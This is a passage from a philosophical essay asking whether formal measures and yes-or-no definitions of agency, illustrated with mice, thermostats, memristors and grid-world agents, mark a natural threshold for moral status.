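But a threshold just above zero would exclude almost nothing. If we treat a coin's landing as a choice between heads and tails, a bent coin that lands heads 51% of the time scores about 0.0002 nats for the goal of landing heads. A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.501 scores about 0.000002 nats, so one would have to watch a million of its moves to gather 2 nats of evidence that it wasn't moving at random. Unless any degree of agency is enough for moral status, this threshold is too low.

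The maximum score is no better as a threshold. Imagine a thermostat that makes a single choice, between heating and not heating, in a room that is equally likely to be too cold or too warm. If it always chooses correctly, it scores 0.69, the same as the mouse that always finds the cheese and well above the mouse that finds it 80% of the time. So the thermostat meets every threshold that any of the mice in this example meets.

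Harder tasks might separate the two, since they raise the maximum score, which is the sum of $\ln n_D$ over all the decisions a system makes. But the maximum also rises with the number of decisions. A cutoff of 5 nats would exclude the flawless mouse after seven trips to the cheese and admit it after eight, even if the mouse hadn't changed. A flawless thermostat that makes one choice a minute scores about 1,000 nats in a day, while a chess player who makes 40 moves in a game, with about 35 legal options each time, can score 142 nats at most. Dividing each score by the maximum for its task would remove this dependence on length, but the thermostat would then score 100%, and a grandmaster who sometimes misses the best move would score less.

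MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the amount of *evidence* that behaviour is goal-directed rather than random, which explains why it grows with the number of decisions. MEG is therefore useful for telling whether a system is pursuing a goal. But a theory of moral status presumably needs a measure of how goal-directed the system is, which is a different quantity from the amount of evidence that it is goal-directed.

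### Jumps that turn out to be something else

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square while avoiding a cliff. An agent with the best possible policy scored 37.8 for that goal. The score fell to 2.4 when they randomised 10% of the agent's moves, to 0.95 at 30% and to 0.20 at 50%. The first 10% of random moves seem to remove nearly all of the score, which looks very much like a jump at the best possible policy.

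It is a steep slope, because under the formula the score approaches 37.8 as the rate of mistakes approaches zero. The steepness probably comes from step 2. The behaviours found there rarely include serious mistakes without also including many minor ones. An agent that moves at random 10% of the time fits none of them well, because its random moves are as likely to take it over the cliff as anywhere else. If the formula includes a search for the best-fitting goal, the same 10% randomness lowers the score much less, from about 34 to 26.

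Tiny changes in a system can also cause enormous changes in its score. Suppose two robots run the same program except for one instruction, which sends the first robot left at a fork and the second right. The program solves the maze on the left perfectly but moves at random in the maze on the right. The first robot could score hundreds of nats and the second close to zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and suggest that considering how a system would behave in different circumstances might solve it. Such a jump in score could hardly matter morally, because each robot would behave just like the other if we moved it to the other maze.

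None of this proves that goal-directedness has no breaks. MacDermott and colleagues made MEG continuous because they thought a sliding scale suited Dennett's view better than a yes-or-no definition of an agent. The formula adds no breaks of its own, but the score jumps if the agent's behaviour does. The betting agent described earlier abruptly starts to look at the evidence when information becomes cheap enough. With a safe payoff of 0.6, its score for the goal of maximising its payoff rises from about 0.01 to 0.08 at that switch.

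### Ratios in place of scores

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. They consider three ways of generating a policy. One is to pick any policy at random. Another is to pick a reward function at random and then a policy that does nearly as well as possible by it. The last does the same with *sparse* reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations, so that a good policy has to look further ahead. The goal-directedness of a policy is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods:

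$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid\text{more goal-directed method})}{P(\pi\mid\text{less goal-directed method})}.$$

If the two methods are equally likely to begin with, then by Bayes' rule this ratio equals the odds that the policy came from the more goal-directed one. A ratio of 2 corresponds to a probability of 2/3. Xu and Rivera can then train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to estimate that probability instead of calculating the ratio directly.

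A ratio of 1, where the two origins are equally likely, isn't a natural dividing line, because the same mouse can be above it, below it or on it depending on what we assign rewards to. Suppose the mouse follows one of four fixed rules: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left, or always go right. A random pick gives the cheese-seeking rule a probability of 1/4. If we assign random rewards to getting the cheese and to missing it, getting it has the higher reward half the time, so cheese-seeking is the best rule with probability 1/2 and its ratio is 2. If we assign the random rewards to the two ends of the corridor instead, the best rule is either "always go left" or "always go right", and the cheese-seeking mouse gets a ratio of 0. If we give a separate random reward to each combination of where the mouse goes and where the cheese is, all four rules are equally likely to be best,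 and the ratio is 1.

Xu and Rivera's own experiments don't point to a break either. They generated 10,000 small random environments, computed the best policy for half of them, and used random policies in the rest. The feature that best distinguished the two groups was whether a policy made the agent stay where it was. They also fine-tuned a language model, Llama 2, on maths problems, giving it feedback on one token of each answer, on ten tokens, or on all of them. They hoped that scarce feedback would act like a sparse reward. A classifier trained to tell the one-token models from the all-token models put the ten-token models in between, as one would expect of a graded property. It is unclear whether that property is goal-directedness or only an effect of how much feedback a model got.

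### Agent or device?

Dennett's idea also allows a direct contest between two explanations. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the hypothesis that a system is an "agent", which we describe by the goal it pursues, with the hypothesis that it is a "device", which we describe by how it responds to each input. Let *E* be the logarithm of how many times more probable the system's behaviour is on the agent hypothesis. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, then

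$$P(\text{agent})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-E}}.$$

The probability is 0.50 at *E* = 0, 0.88 at 2 nats and 0.99 at 5 nats. The same S-shaped function created a false break in the five agency scores earlier, and it can create one here.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons, while under the device hypothesis, it reacts to whatever is in front of it and to its own last move. The table gives their results as evidence for the agent hypothesis, with the probabilities that follow from two starting probabilities.

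| What the triangle did | Evidence for "agent" (nats) | P(agent), even prior odds | P(agent), prior odds of 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the walls | −25.5 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Ran in circles | −19.5 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Moved at random | −2.5 | 0.08 | below 0.01 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 6.9 | above 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Reached a balloon by a roundabout route | 11.5 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

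The 50% point is where the agent explanation becomes more probable than the device explanation, and its position depends on the observer's prior beliefs. Someone who thinks that agents are a hundred times rarer than devices needs 4.6 nats of evidence (the natural logarithm of 100) to reach 50%. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, even the triangle that went straight to a balloon has only a 0.49 probability of being an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling the probability subjective and saying that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

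The measured evidence of agency also depends on how long one watches. The triangle that took a roundabout route used 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it provides more evidence of agency than the one that went straight to its balloon, partly because the observer had a longer path to explain.

The most striking case is a triangle that heads for one balloon, then changes course and goes to another. The evidence favours agency by 34 nats if the agent hypothesis allows for changes of goal, but counts against it by 28 nats if it doesn't. The same path can therefore make agency look almost certain or almost certainly absent. This should worry anyone who hopes to base moral status on the ability to revise one's goals, because the wrong list of hypotheses makes a being that changes its mind look like a mindless device.

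Even choosing the list of devices is difficult. Orseau and colleagues consider including every device that a computer could simulate, with longer programs treated as less likely. But some of those programs compute what an agent would do and then do it, so the evidence for "agent" can never exceed a fixed amount. Taking computing time into account weakens this limit, but may make everything look like an agent. To fix this, they suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily, for instance by counting the length of a goal's description twice, which may be sensible, though the factor of two is clearly a choice.

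They place the thermostat "on the knife edge", because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the board game Go, is much further toward the agent side. It can play well by simply reacting to the board, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. So a system can be far past the crossover without doing any planning, if its machinery takes long enough to describe. The length of that description is a good reason to talk about the system's goals, but a strange reason to think that we owe it anything.

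### Does agency depend on the observer's frame?

Some researchers conclude that there is no observer-independent fact to find. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a "reference frame", a set of commitments that the observer has to bring. They take a standard account on which agency has four conditions, and argue that each depends on such a commitment:

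- *Being a separate individual.* Someone has to decide where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
- *Being the source of its own actions.* A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall, but a bird is the source of its wingbeats. To test this formally, one needs a causal model, and the same system can come out as an agent or not depending on which variables the model contains.
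- *Having a goal.* Any behaviour fits some goal. A rock might have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. One needs a further principle, such as a preference for simplicity, to rule these out.
- *Adapting.* A rule that gives a different output for each input adapts, if any change in output counts. If only a change in the rule itself counts, it doesn't.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion, that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Much of their case concerns how goals are described. A mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or cheese within the next minute, and MEG often can't distinguish these goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system affects an outcome only through an intermediate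 state, it is at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. If the mouse can eat the cheese only by reaching a certain square, its score for reaching the square is at least as high as its score for eating.

Some of their other objections are weaker. They imagine a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes, and say that whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole, according to MEG, depends on how we set up the problem. But if every choice leads to the same utility, MEG is zero by definition, which seems the right answer. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given a network's raw weights could not tell which task it had learned. The failure of these classifiers on these networks doesn't show that the weights contained no information about the task.

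I think the best reply to both papers is that a measurement can depend on a frame of reference without depending on anyone's opinion. A seated passenger on a train is stationary relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, and both are facts. Likewise, the 80% mouse's score depends on which goal is being measured (0.19 for getting the cheese and 0 for ending up on the left), but not on who does the calculation.

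Some frames are also better than others. Abel and colleagues' examples show that we have to choose a frame, but not that the choice is "arbitrary", as they repeatedly call it. They say that they have no formal proof, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Some choices fail obvious tests. For example, they observe that a broken thermostat, with its output stuck at 20 degrees, can be understood as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. But if it had the goal that we attribute to a working thermostat, which is to match the dial, turning the dial to 18 would change its output, and it doesn't.

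Looking inside a system can also help to choose between frames. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through grids towards a goal square. The share of optimal moves fell steadily as the task got harder, from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. They then trained a second network to read a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Comparing the model's behaviour with the real grid therefore underestimates how consistently it pursues the goal, because many of its errors are about where things are.

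That is promising, but the evidence that the model *uses* this map is weak. The decoder identified only about 70% of the cells correctly, and the model's moves fitted the real grid somewhat better than they fitted the single most probable decoded map. Arghal and colleagues couldn't change the model's choices by altering the activity in individual layers, and had to alter all the layers at once.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also looks for goals inside language models, in this case while the models write computer code. It reports evidence that a model repeatedly infers its goal from the preceding text rather than carrying a stored goal forward. Whether such a model keeps a goal depends partly on what we mean by keeping one.

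Frame-dependence is a problem for a threshold, even though it doesn't make goal-directedness subjective. A passenger can be moving relative to one thing and still relative to another, but whether a mouse matters morally can't depend on which variables we choose, since either we wrong it by hurting it or we don't. Someone who wants to base moral status on agency therefore needs a feature that stays the same under every reasonable frame, or a reason why one frame is the morally relevant one. A number's position on a scale is unlikely to be such a feature.

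### Stages, levels and classes

Several recent proposals divide the scale into kinds. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agency, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that sorts AI systems into numbered levels. On its scale for purpose, a system at level 0 has no representation of a goal, one at level 1 can restate its goals but is easy to redirect, and one at level 2 can maintain them for a short time. "Easy to redirect" and "a short time" are matters of degree, so the lines between these levels are not natural thresholds. They may still be what a regulator needs, since the levels are meant for managing risk and a stipulated cutoff can serve that purpose.

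*From Prediction to Self* (2026) describes six stages in the development of very small neural systems, each marked by a different informational quantity. At the second stage, for example, the system's action starts to carry information about its next observation beyond what its internal state carries. This threshold resembles the zero point of MEG. It isn't arbitrary, but a thermostat whose switch sometimes sticks at random would cross it, because knowing whether the heating is on helps predict the next temperature reading.

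Hafez, Nazeri and Reid (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, measure the fraction of a system's information that its observations, actions and outcomes share. They claim to prove that this fraction cannot exceed 0.5 outside quantum physics, and that it is lower still when the system selects its own actions. The 0.5 figure is derived rather than chosen, but it is a maximum, not a threshold for agency. A score of 0.3 could result from the system selecting its actions or from a noisy connection to its surroundings.

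The most direct claim to have found a difference in kind comes from Brett Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They object that frame-dependence would make agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". Their alternative is to look at how a system processes information:

- Class I systems react to the current input and have no memory.
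- Class II systems have memory, but follow a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change their own rule as a result of what they have done.

On this view, only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. This boundary has advantages over a numerical measure because it depends on how a system works rather than how much of some property it has, and because one can test for it by giving a system the same input at different times.

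But it turns out to depend on the frame as well. In a Class III system, the rule $T$ changes after each output $R$ according to

$$T_{t+1}=G(T_t,R_t),$$

where $G$ itself stays fixed. If we count the current rule as part of what the system remembers, then we have a system with a larger memory and a fixed rule, which belongs in Class II. This is the point that Abel and colleagues make about adaptation. One example of a Class III system that Brett Kagan and colleagues give is an electronic component that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. Its sensitivity is one more stored quantity, and fixed equations govern how it changes. The thermostat causes trouble at the lower boundary, too. They put the classical on/off thermostat in Class I, and the "bang-bang" thermostat, which also works by switching fully on or off, in Class II.

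Perhaps one could defend the boundary with a principled distinction between a system's rule and its memory. Even then, the boundary would be awkwardly placed for a theory of moral status, because an engineer could get a thermostat into Class III by adding a circuit that makes it slightly less sensitive each time it switches the heating on.

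## Do yes-or-no definitions of an agent supply a boundary?

Some definitions of agency classify a system as an agent or not instead of giving it a score, so nobody has to decide where on a scale agency begins. We can test whether such a definition marks a natural break by taking a system that counts as an agent and changing it as little as possible until it no longer counts. If the change has to add or remove something substantial, the break reflects a difference in mechanism. If an arbitrarily small change is enough, the definition is a cutoff on a graded quantity, usually at zero.

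### Would it choose differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its way of choosing if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think that comparing "agent" and "device" explanations could lead us to mistake this rock for an agent, because the comparison is based only on what a system actually does.

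Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It heads left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. A mouse that heads right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.70,$$

and a mouse that heads left gets it with probability 0.30. Now an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The odds reverse, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts heading left.

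But a change in behaviour isn't enough to show agency. Suppose the experimenter chills the floor to make more ice, and the cold also stiffens the spring of a clockwork mouse. The clockwork mouse then moves differently, but not because of where its movements lead. The test therefore also cuts the link between the mouse's choice and everything that follows from it, for instance by moving the mouse to a random square whatever it does. A real mouse then has no reason to adjust to where the cheese is, but the clockwork mouse still slows down in the cold. A similar check shows that the real mouse is after the cheese and not a particular square. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice.

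A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, for most programs that learn by trial and error, they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program, whose rule no longer changes. This may be a good way to trace where goal-directed behaviour comes from, but it's hard to see how anyone could wrong a thermostat and its designers taken as a single being.

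Suppose a clockwork mouse always heads right, and a near neighbour has an added device that makes it do whatever is best on a fraction ε of trials. While the cheese is mostly on the right, the two mice behave identically. Once the cheese is mostly on the left, the modified mouse heads left on a fraction ε of trials, and its overall chance of getting the cheese is 0.30 + 0.40ε. If ε is 0.001, its success rate is 30.04%, compared with 30% for the original, and an experimenter would need about 3,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it head left at least once.

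This mouse is an agent by the test, because the test asks only whether behaviour differs *at all* between the two conditions:

$$P(\text{left}\mid q=0.9)\neq P(\text{left}\mid q=0.1).$$

The mouse would still pass the test if ε were one in a billion, and would fail only if ε were zero. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a system's rule with complete precision would take infinitely many trials, so no experiment could show that a mouse isn't adapting very slightly. The test also requires adaptation to only one possible change in the world, so a mouse that adapted to one change in a million and ignored the rest would pass.

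A defender could reply that the proof that this procedure works assumes agents choose optimally in every situation, and an optimal mouse can't adapt by 0.1%. With the cheese mostly on the right, its best choice switches abruptly from right to left as *p* falls below 0.5. But this is a change in how one agent behaves as the ice gets worse, and it doesn't separate agents from anything else. Requiring perfect choices would also mean that no actual mouse counts as an agent.

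This definition is still frame-dependent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. One of their examples is a learning program with an "actor", which picks actions, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring. When the model includes all the variables, the procedure finds two agents. A coarser model of the same program contains one agent, and Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. If every agent had moral status, the number of beings we owed something to would depend on how detailed our model was. In another example, the procedure merges a human and a robot that share a goal into a single agent, though Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error that future work should fix.

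Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the definition but call agency "not a binary notion". They divide it into producing actions that serve an objective, modelling the outcomes of those actions, and adapting when those outcomes change. A thermostat has no model of outcomes of its own and doesn't adapt. A self-driving car adjusts to road conditions, a robotic gripper can update its grip settings after a failure, and a human can abandon one strategy for another. This spectrum is compatible with a yes-or-no definition, because systems that all count as agents can still differ in how much agency they have.

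### Can its internal states be read as beliefs?

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look at a system's internal states instead. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, someone tries to collect as much reward as possible over time in a world whose state they can't see directly, so they have to act on signals that depend on that state. A doctor treating a patient based on symptoms faces a similar problem. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if we can consistently interpret its internal states as the beliefs of something solving such a problem.

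Let *m* be the system's internal state and ψ(*m*) the belief that the reading assigns to it. The reading is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- When a signal moves the system from *m* to *m*′, the belief ψ(*m*′) is exactly what Bayes' rule gives for someone who held ψ(*m*) and received that signal.
- The system's output in state *m* is the optimal action for someone who believes ψ(*m*).

The beliefs needn't be true, since a system can reason consistently from a false picture of the world. How the system came to exist doesn't matter either, though it does in the view of Kenton and colleagues.

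In a worked example that Biehl and Virgo take from Sondik, a machine holds a number *m* between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability that the world is in one of two states. The machine produces one output when *m* is below 0.1188 and another when it is above. If *m* starts at 0.5, a certain signal changes it to 0.648 and a second such signal changes it to about 0.66148, the same values that Bayes' rule gives.

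A similar machine stores only three decimal places, so it moves to 0.661. It will make almost exactly the same choices, but it is not a consistent solution to this problem. Biehl and Virgo leave approximate reasoning out of their definition to keep it simple, and they don't claim that their assumptions are realistic. One could extend the definition to allow small errors, but someone would then have to stipulate a cutoff for how far off a belief may be, such as 0.001 or 0.05.

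The demand for exactness also has the stranger consequence that a simple thermostat qualifies as an agent. Suppose a thermostat has two internal states, "cold" and "warm", which record its last temperature reading, and it heats the room only in the "cold" state. We can invent a decision problem in which the hidden fact is whether the last reading was cold, and the rewards are for heating if it was and not heating if it wasn't. The thermostat always has the right belief about this and always takes the best action, so it qualifies. We can do the same for any machine whose next state follows with certainty from its current state and its input, by letting the hidden fact be the machine's own state and rewarding whatever the machine does in that state. Even a thermostat stuck on "off" qualifies, because we can reward it for staying off.

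Suppose that, once in a trillion readings, the thermostat records the opposite of what it should. After a cold reading, it will almost certainly be in the "cold" state, but it might be in the "warm" one. The definition requires *every* state that could follow a signal to carry the belief that Bayes' rule gives, so both states must carry the same belief. But the definition allows only one action for each belief, and the thermostat heats in the "cold" state and not in the "warm" one. So this thermostat doesn't solve any decision problem.

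A flawless thermostat is therefore an agent, but one that errs once in a trillion readings isn't. A human brain presumably fails too, because it is noisy. This is a serious objection to using the definition as a threshold for moral status, though not to Biehl and Virgo's project, since they offer the definition as a step towards a theory of agency and say that other notions of an agent are possible. To exclude the flawless thermostat, we would have to judge how contrived a decision problem can be before we rule it out, and to include brains, we would have to judge how much error to tolerate.

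### Can it change its own rules?

The three classes of Brett Kagan and colleagues divide systems that only react from those that have memory and those that change their own rules. Their equations show more precisely where the boundaries lie. If *I* is the input, *R* the output and ε random noise, then a Class I system obeys

$$R(t)=\alpha(t)\,I(t)+\varepsilon(t),$$

where the multiplier α can vary over time but never depends on the input. A Class II system applies a fixed operation $\mathcal{T}$ to the input:

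$$R(t)=\mathcal{T}[I(t)]+\varepsilon(t).$$

This operation can filter the input or compare it with a threshold, so nobody could work out the input from the output. In Class III, the operation itself changes in response to the system's past outputs.

By these equations, the on/off thermostat belongs in Class II with the "bang-bang" one, because nobody could work out the temperature from the position of the switch. The "thermostat" that Brett Kagan and colleagues simulate does fit Class I, but only because its switch goes on and off on a fixed cycle, whatever the input.

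They compare this switch with two simulated versions of a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. The ordinary version is in Class II, and the modified version, which also adjusts its own sensitivity and offset, is in Class III.

When the input oscillates smoothly, plotting output against input gives two straight lines for the switch. The ordinary memristor gives a loop, because its response depends on what came before, and each cycle retraces the last. The modified memristor's loop gradually drifts. As the input's frequency rises from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the modified memristor becomes more sensitive, while the ordinary one's sensitivity settles at a constant level. In another test, the modified memristor's timing slips a little more with each cycle, whereas the switch has no delay and the ordinary memristor has a constant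 one.

So several measures agree about which system is adaptive. But Brett Kagan and colleagues wrote the adaptation into the modified memristor's equations themselves, so the agreement shows that the measures can detect adaptation, and not that systems in general fall into separate classes. The equations for the sensitivity *A* and the offset *b* are

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\gamma_A\left(\sigma^2-\sigma_*^2\right),\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=\gamma_b\left(\eta_*-\bar\eta\right),$$

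where each bracket measures how far the component's recent activity departs from a target. The constants $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_b$ set how fast it adapts.

We can build near neighbours by turning these constants down. At zero, *A* and *b* stay fixed, and the component is in Class II, as an ordinary memristor with a constant multiplier and offset. At any other value, it is in Class III. If both rates were a billion times lower, a drift that now takes 50 seconds would take about 1,600 years. The link from the component's activity to its own settings is a real difference in mechanism that an engineer could find in the circuit, but it can be too weak to affect anything the component will ever do.

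Brett Kagan and colleagues deny that membership of Class III is enough for moral status. They think membership is probably necessary for capacities that might confer moral status, such as self-direction or a conception of a good life, but that only *conscious* agency would confer it. They therefore don't have to say that a barely adaptive memristor matters morally. It's less clear that the boundary works even as a necessary condition. Imagine a being that has everything else moral status requires but slowly loses its ability to adapt. If the boundary is what counts, the being keeps its moral status until the last trace of adaptation disappears, and then loses all of it. That is hard to believe unless the being also loses something else as the ability fades, in which case that other thing is probably what matters.

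### Does it maintain itself?

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, start from biology. A living cell makes and repairs the enzymes, membrane channels and other structures that keep it going, whereas a thermostat relies on other people for its sensor, its target temperature and its repairs. López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four conditions:

- *Autonomy*: the system regenerates the structures that sustain it, while matter and energy flow through it.
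- *Goal-directedness*: its activity tends to keep it in, or return it to, conditions in which it can survive.
- *Agency*: it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of what might happen, using an organisation that it produced itself.
- *Open-endedness*: it can rebuild what it senses, how it acts and what counts as success.

A flame lacks autonomy because it doesn't make or repair the things that sustain it. A virus on its own also lacks autonomy, although inside a host it can take part in processes that resemble agency. The theory doesn't require an agent to be made of living matter, so an artificial system could qualify if it maintained itself in a comparable way and had its own standards of success.

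The conditions can't all be ranked in a single order. López-Díaz and Gershenson diagram a cell-like system, using arrows to show which processes produce or regulate which others, and then delete arrows. One diagram ranks above another only if it contains all the other's arrows. Deleting the arrows for sensing and response leaves a system that maintains itself but is not an agent. After several more deletions, the diagram splits into two fragments, and neither ranks above the other. In one fragment, earlier products influence later reactions, which is a kind of memory, but the fragment can't produce all its own working parts. In the other, two processes keep each other going.

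A bacterium repairs itself but has little foresight. An AI system that plans has some foresight but depends on engineers for its upkeep. If agency is compared on each of these relations separately, neither has more agency than the other. This is a problem for any theory that puts moral status at a point on a single scale of agency, because the threshold would have to be a list of required relations rather than a number. A theorist with such a list wouldn't have to explain why the threshold is 5 and not 4, but would still have to say how fully each relation must be present.

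Two people might differ only in that one has a pacemaker. Her heartbeat depends on a device that her body did not make and cannot repair. If autonomy required her to regenerate *every* part that sustains her, she would not be autonomous, which is absurd. López-Díaz and Gershenson describe their conditions as defeasible (open to exceptions) and allow for degrees of closure, so they can accept that she is autonomous. But we then need to know how many exceptions the definition allows.

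The arrows for sensing raise the same difficulty. In the probabilistic version of the theory, an arrow means that the probabilities for one process depend on the state of another. The arrow is absent only if there is no influence at all, so a bacterium whose receptors hardly affected its swimming would still have one.

The theory does suggest one break that is more than a cut at zero. Because parts wear out, a system survives only if it replaces them before they fail. Here is a simple model of this, in which *x* is the share of a system's parts that are working, *r* is the rate at which working parts replace broken ones, and *d* is the rate at which parts fail:

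$$\frac{dx}{dt}=r\,x(1-x)-d\,x.$$

If *r* is greater than *d*, the share of working parts, *x*, settles at 1 − *d*/*r*. Half of the parts work when *r* is twice *d*, and about 1% work when *r* is 1% greater than *d*. If *r* is equal to *d* or lower, all the parts eventually fail. Nobody chose the point where *r* equals *d*, and no smooth rescaling could remove it, because the long-run share of working parts is zero until *r* exceeds *d* and then rises. But this point separates systems that can sustain themselves from systems that can't, and every living bacterium and daffodil is on the same side as humans. A philosopher who put the threshold there would be basing moral status on something close to life rather than agency.

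### What a cut at zero can justify

Apart from this last case, the near neighbours all flip the verdict in much the same way.

| Definition | What separates agents from other systems | What can be as small as we like |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | A causal link from the effects of actions to the way of choosing them | How much the system adapts |
| Biehl and Virgo | An exact match with ideal reasoning and choice | The error that disqualifies a system |
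| Kagan and colleagues | A causal link from a system's activity to its own rule | The rate of adaptation |
| López-Díaz and Gershenson | A set of causal links for self-maintenance and anticipation | The strength of each link |

Biehl and Virgo's definition counts a system as an agent only if its error is exactly zero, whereas the other definitions exclude a system if the strength of its causal link is zero. Biehl and Virgo's boundary is only a cutoff on a graded quantity. The other boundaries mark a difference in mechanism, because a causal link is either present or absent, but each link also has a graded strength, which the definition ignores unless it is zero.

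Zero adaptation, like a score of zero on MEG, isn't an arbitrary place to cut, so a theorist who put the threshold there could answer the charge that nothing justifies choosing it over a neighbouring level. But this threshold strengthens Ebert's other complaint, that a momentous moral difference would rest on an insignificant difference in fact. The difference between having no adaptation and having some can be as insignificant as we like, and learning that a mouse's adaptation is above zero tells us almost nothing about what it will do.

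A mechanism would be a better candidate for a threshold if a small amount of it were useless, so that systems had either a lot of it or none. The betting agent looked at either a lot of evidence or none, because looking at a little was never worthwhile.

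## Is control by a model of the world different in kind from habit?

A driver whose office has moved may check a map on the first morning and take a new road because she expects it to lead to the new building. A week later, distracted, she may take the old turn, which has worked hundreds of times before. Psychologists and computer scientists have developed a theory of these two ways of choosing actions, and several philosophers see an important boundary of agency between them. This boundary looks more useful than one between systems that adapt and systems that don't, because a system that can predict the results of its actions can respond to a change without first experiencing the consequences.

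### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Under *model-free* control, a system stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* gives the full rule for tasks with several steps. For a single step, it reduces to

$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(r-Q_{\text{old}}),$$

where *r* is the reward just received and α is the learning rate. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing a lever is worth 10, and then something makes the food pellets worthless to it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value is still 10 before the rat presses again, 9 after one more press and about 3.5 after ten.

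Under *model-based* control, a system stores what each action leads to and how good each outcome is, and combines the two when it has to choose:

$$Q(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,V(s).$$

In model-based evaluation, when the value of the pellets falls to 0, the value of pressing the lever also falls to 0, even before the rat presses it again. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) describe model-free evaluation as retrospective and model-based evaluation as prospective.

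This is why model-based control is a candidate for the point at which a system starts to act *because of* the outcome it expects. The model-free rat's stored value of 10 doesn't record what the lever produces, and it would be the same if the lever had produced equally rewarding sips of water.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin puts the beginning of agency earlier than this. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that machines trained by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards, are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answers, are not. Both kinds learn to produce different outputs for different inputs. But Butlin explains that reinforcement learning is sensitive to what the outputs are good for, so it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on the inputs they get next. A model-free system can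 do that. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds that systems which use a model to search ahead are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". Such a chess program picks a move because its model predicts that the move will win, and it is natural to call the predicted win its reason.

Others hold that any agency requires a model. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of agents is the ability to model what would happen if they acted in various ways. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. None of these claims is about moral status. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin says that sentience is arguably sufficient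 for moral status and possibly necessary.

### What rats do when the food turns bad

In the 1990s the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine proposed two criteria for telling whether a rat presses a lever out of habit or for the sake of the food. An action is goal-directed if it depends both on the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome (the "belief" criterion) and on whether the animal currently wants that outcome (the "desire" criterion).

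To test for belief, experimenters can start delivering pellets just as often when the rat does not press as when it does. Food still follows its presses as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely, and a rat that is sensitive to this will press less.

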